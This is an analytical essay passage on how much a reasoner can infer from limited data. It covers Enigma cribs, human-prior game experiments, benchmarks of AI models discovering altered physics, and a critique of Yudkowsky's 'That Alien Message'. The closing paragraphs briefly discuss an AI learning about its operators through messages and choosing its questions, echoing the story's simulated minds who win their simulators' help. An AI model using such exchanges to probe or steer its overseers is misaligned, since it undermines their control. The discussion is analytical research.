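Some background knowledge is general, such as physics or the statistics of a language, and some is specific to the target, such as how one weather station began its reports. The station's opening, *Wetter für die Nacht*, was written for Enigma as the 18 letters WETTERFUERDIENACHT. Knowing all 18 letters exactly provides about 85 bits of information. If German is as redundant as English, about 58 of those bits come from knowing the language and the other 27 from knowing the station's habit.

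Those 27 bits mattered because the bombe could test only for exact letters, not for whether a text looked like German. The messages contained enough information to be solved without guessed phrases, and modern programs can often solve them that way because they can test for resemblance to German.

Background knowledge of this kind saves work, and a reasoner with more computing power may not need it. The purchased keys Rejewski used were probably the same kind of knowledge. One day's messages roughly determined the rotor wiring, but he didn't know how to solve the equations without the keys.

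Some background knowledge supplies facts that the data don't contain. The digits of a telephone number don't reveal that it belongs to a hotline for people with multiple sclerosis, and the tank analysts couldn't have worked out a mould's output from the number pressed into a tyre. A better reasoner would still have to get such facts from elsewhere, but would notice sooner that they were missing and might think of an easier way to get them.

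### Hiding what people know about games

Researchers can remove background knowledge in an experiment, which they can't do with historical cases. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a simple computer game in which the player has to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They told players nothing about the goal. They made several versions of the game that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route, and recruited 120 new players for each.

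| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space was disguised and no two platforms looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
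| Plain blocks were hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Objects, meanings, uses and likenesses were all hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key first. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door. The 20-minute average in the last row probably understates the difficulty, because many players gave up, even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

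Dubey and colleagues concluded that general knowledge, such as knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating, matters even more than specific knowledge, such as knowing that keys open doors. The evidence for this ranking is fairly weak. Hiding the objects' meanings added 2.5 minutes, and then hiding which blocks were objects added another 3.4. These increases are similar, and they might have been different if the researchers had hidden things in another order.

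They also compared people with a learning program that had almost no knowledge of the world. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. The program needed about 4 million either way, so even without familiar pictures, people needed only about one key press for every 600 the program made. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left, and they may also be better at learning. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

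Even the program had some built-in knowledge. It took nearly twice as long when no two platforms or ladders looked alike, probably because its type of neural network tends to treat similar patterns the same way.

Background knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another game, a robot stood near a princess, with rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

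### AI models in worlds with different laws

Researchers can't easily remove what a language model has learned, but they can test it in a world where some of that knowledge is false. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) simulates 22 such worlds. In some, gravity weakens with distance in an unfamiliar way. Others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension. The model chooses where to release test particles, sees their paths with random error added, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts new paths. It passes only if the predictions are accurate and the explanation is nearly complete.

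The best of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26 percent of the worlds on an average attempt and passed half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds. The researchers think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it instead of reconsidering what kind of law it was. This resembles what the Iraq analysts did with the tubes.

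The models did worst when something important was hidden, such as a third species of particle. The two strongest, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did better when they chose their own experiments than when they were given random ones, but choosing made little difference for the open-weights models. Well-chosen experiments give more information from the same number of observations, so choosing them well is one way a stronger reasoner can need less data.

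These worlds still resemble ours in having particles that push and pull each other through space, and the model's instructions include a warning that the laws may differ from ours. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can revise its knowledge of physics, rather than whether it could succeed without any.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave no such warning. The models they tested could push, throw and weigh objects in simulated rooms, and build tools, but had no assigned task. The researchers had changed one physical law in 14 of the 15 rooms. GPT-6 Astra discovered the change in 16.7 percent of its attempts, and the other 11 models never did.

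In one room, an unseen force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object paused that force for a while. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving unexpectedly, dropped its planned experiment and measured the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

In another room, whenever a red ball and a blue ball collided, the red one turned blue and the blue one turned red. Two collisions could not show whether the balls were exchanging colours or each switching between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra therefore tried two red balls. Switching would have turned both blue, but both stayed red, so the balls were exchanging colours.

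A report counted as a discovery only if it named the law fully and supported every claim with a recorded experiment. Claude Opus 5 named the right law in 16.7 percent of its attempts, almost as often as GPT-6 Astra's 19.0 percent, but none of its reports met the standard of evidence. Another OpenAI model graded the reports and may have favoured GPT-6 Astra's style of reporting.

When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a task and a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6 percent. The percentages fit three attempts in each of the 14 rooms, so this would be a rise from 7 to 12 discoveries in 42 attempts, which could be luck. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because the model stopped after about 40 either way. In the one room with ordinary physics, graders rejected 36 percent of the reports from all models for claiming a strange law or giving an explanation the evidence didn't support.

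Models do much better in an unfamiliar world when they get feedback on whether they are succeeding. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with a human baseline. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reported 99.9 percent for the same model with OpenAI's own harness. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent by December with a special adapter.

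Much of that difference probably comes from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model scored much higher once it could keep its previous reasoning and condense that reasoning when it grew too long. A model that forgets its experiments has to collect the same data again. Current models can evidently learn the rules of a new game about as efficiently as people, although people designed these games to have levels to complete and goals to find.

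Working out the rules can be harder than using them. In *DiG-bench* (2026), another set of games with hidden rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all but one of the games once researchers supplied the rules.

Invented languages are a less conclusive test so far. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models translate 21 of them, including Esperanto. Models did better with languages whose words came from natural ones, as expected if they were drawing on languages they already knew. But all 21 languages were public, so the models may have seen them in training.

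Puzzles in which a few translated sentences contain all the necessary rules avoid some of this difficulty. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes deleting individual sentences to see which questions depend on them. A model that still answers correctly without the sentence it needs must be guessing or using outside knowledge.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made a much bolder claim about what a reasoner could do with little data. His story *That Alien Message* is set in a world where the average person is about as clever as the brightest few in ours. One night the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit a second. After a month and a half the people have about 4.2 million bits, which turn out to be a kind of picture. They study it for ten years before the next one arrives, and by the third they have largely worked out the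 physics of the universe the pictures came from.

The senders are slow and not very bright, and they are running the people's universe as a simulation. The people stand for an AI and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky then says that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He adds that general relativity might still rank below Newton's theory, but would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

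At least three frames are needed to show acceleration, because two give only an average speed. If the camera takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts to fall at the first, the apple drops 5.4 millimetres by the second frame and another 16.3 by the third, which shows that its speed has changed.

The argument has these premises:

1. The frames hold enough bits. Three uncompressed frames of 640 × 480 pixels contain about 22 million, while a program stating the equations of general relativity might need only a few thousand.
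2. Simple laws start with an advantage. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's prior for each extra bit of length.
3. Computation is no obstacle. The ideal reasoner can run every program, which no real computer could do.

Yudkowsky treats the ideal as an upper limit on inference, and thinks that even the people in his story come nowhere near it. He is right that the limit may be far above anything humans have achieved, but he doesn't establish how much of that distance a real machine could cover.

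Evidence from small experiments is mixed. In 2022, members of LessWrong received a file, supposedly from aliens, and had to find the program that generated it. They succeeded in two days, helped by recognising a standard format that computers use to store numbers. This was background knowledge about human engineering, and real aliens would be unlikely to use the same format.

*Challenge* then set a harder version, with a program that was also short but took nearly ten minutes to run on its author's laptop. If every guess took that long, one laptop would need about 21 million years to try every 40-bit program. A clever solver would skip most of them, but finding even a short program can take a great deal of computation.

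### Would the apple favour Einstein?

titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, published a long reply in 2023. He takes the claim to mean that a few frames would make Newton's or Einstein's theory a likely explanation, and argues that they would do nothing of the kind.

According to Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples half a metre apart is far too weak for a webcam to detect, so on video they fall side by side. titotal calculates an acceleration about ten times too low, because he doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass of 0.1 kilograms. The correct figure, about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, supports his conclusion just as well. That acceleration would move one apple towards the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom in the fifteenth of a second between the first and third frames.

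Many explanations simpler than Newton's fit the same frames. The ground might push or pull everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation needs an invisible object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres away.

The numbers strongly support titotal here. By Newton's law, gravity weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million per metre of height, which would change the 10.9-millimetre difference between the apple's two drops by about 3 millionths of a millimetre. At the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by even less, about one part in a billion. The apple's path is therefore almost equally probable under a constant force, Newton's theory and Einstein's, so their ranking depends on the priors, which favour a constant force because it is the simplest.

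titotal also objects to counting pixels as if each were fresh evidence. Neighbouring pixels mostly repeat each other, and many of the rest describe the apple's skin or the light in the room. A photograph taken with the lens cap on tells a reasoner almost nothing, however many pixels it has. Yudkowsky's story makes a similar concession, that a bit says nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

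One good reply is that the original claim was only that the reasoner would consider general relativity, not believe it. Another is that simplicity is harder to judge than it looks. Einstein's equations are short for someone who already knows the mathematics of curved space, and they explain naturally why objects of different weights fall at the same rate. Einstein started from that fact, and his own way of thinking about it was close to the accelerating spaceship example.

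A real video also contains more than the apple's path. Shadows show where the light comes from, and the way a blade of grass bends gives some information about forces and materials. The video implies that apples can grow and somebody can build a camera, which rules out many possible laws of physics.

The first reply makes the claim defensible but much less impressive. A reasoner that lists all simple laws will have general relativity on its list before it sees any frames, so the apple contributes very little. The point about simplicity is fair, but a program's length depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but with three frames it could determine the ranking, just as an assumed upper limit determined the estimate from a single captured tank.

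The best reply appeals to the rest of the picture, but a program that reproduces the frames from universal laws must also specify the planet, the apple, the light and the camera. A program that describes a red patch moving down a screen can leave most of that out. Suppose the universal laws need 5,000 more bits than a rule for this one apple, and save 50 bits for each further kind of event they explain. They then give the shorter description only if there are more than 100 further kinds of event to explain. Three frames contain few, whereas a long and varied video might contain enough.

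titotal had one more objection. The pictures of an apple and grass in his post were computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither theory of gravity. A reasoner that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made. It could still argue that the artist had copied real apples from a world with real gravity, but that inference depends on knowing about artists.

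The claim is therefore defensible as Yudkowsky worded it, but it doesn't support the idea that a superintelligence could work out the laws of physics from a moment of video. The people in his story already have mathematics, a physics of their own and many brilliant scientists, and they can test their theories on each new picture.

### An AI that has never read about people

The same reasoning applies to whether an AI trained only on technical data, with no history, fiction or conversation, could work out what people are like.

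A stronger reasoner could probably learn a lot about human bodies and behaviour from the things people make. Screens mix three colours because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and audio equipment leaves out sounds too high for people to hear. The size of a keyboard suggests roughly how big a hand is. Passwords and locks suggest that people sometimes take what isn't theirs. The historical cases contain similar traces of human habits. German factories skipped to the next block of 100 serial numbers because they counted in tens, and the Enigma's designers wired its entry wheel in alphabetical order.

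But the solvers understood such traces because they already knew about people. Rejewski thought of alphabetical order, and of operators choosing AAA, because he could imagine what a German engineer or a lazy clerk might do. A reasoner without that knowledge might still find the pattern in the messages, but to explain it as laziness, it would have to invent the idea of laziness and prefer it to every other explanation.

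None of the cases tests a reasoner without background knowledge about people. Every human solver had lived among people, and the language models had read an enormous amount of human writing. Tutte's work on Tunny comes closest, because he found the sizes of the wheels from patterns in the key alone. That is good evidence that a reasoner can recover a mechanism from its output, but little evidence about whether it can recover the character of the people who built the mechanism. A direct test would be to train a model only on technical data and then ask it to predict how people behave in situations the data don't describe.

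The people in Yudkowsky's story study the creatures simulating them only after thousands of years of pictures, some of which show the creatures trying to teach a word for "rock". They persuade the creatures to help only after learning how to send signals back. The story therefore doesn't claim that anyone could learn psychology from a falling apple.

Being able to send signals matters as much in reality. An AI that could exchange messages with its operators would no longer be limited to technical data, because it would learn something about people from every reply. It could also choose its questions, as Rochefort's team did when it arranged for Midway to report a shortage of water.
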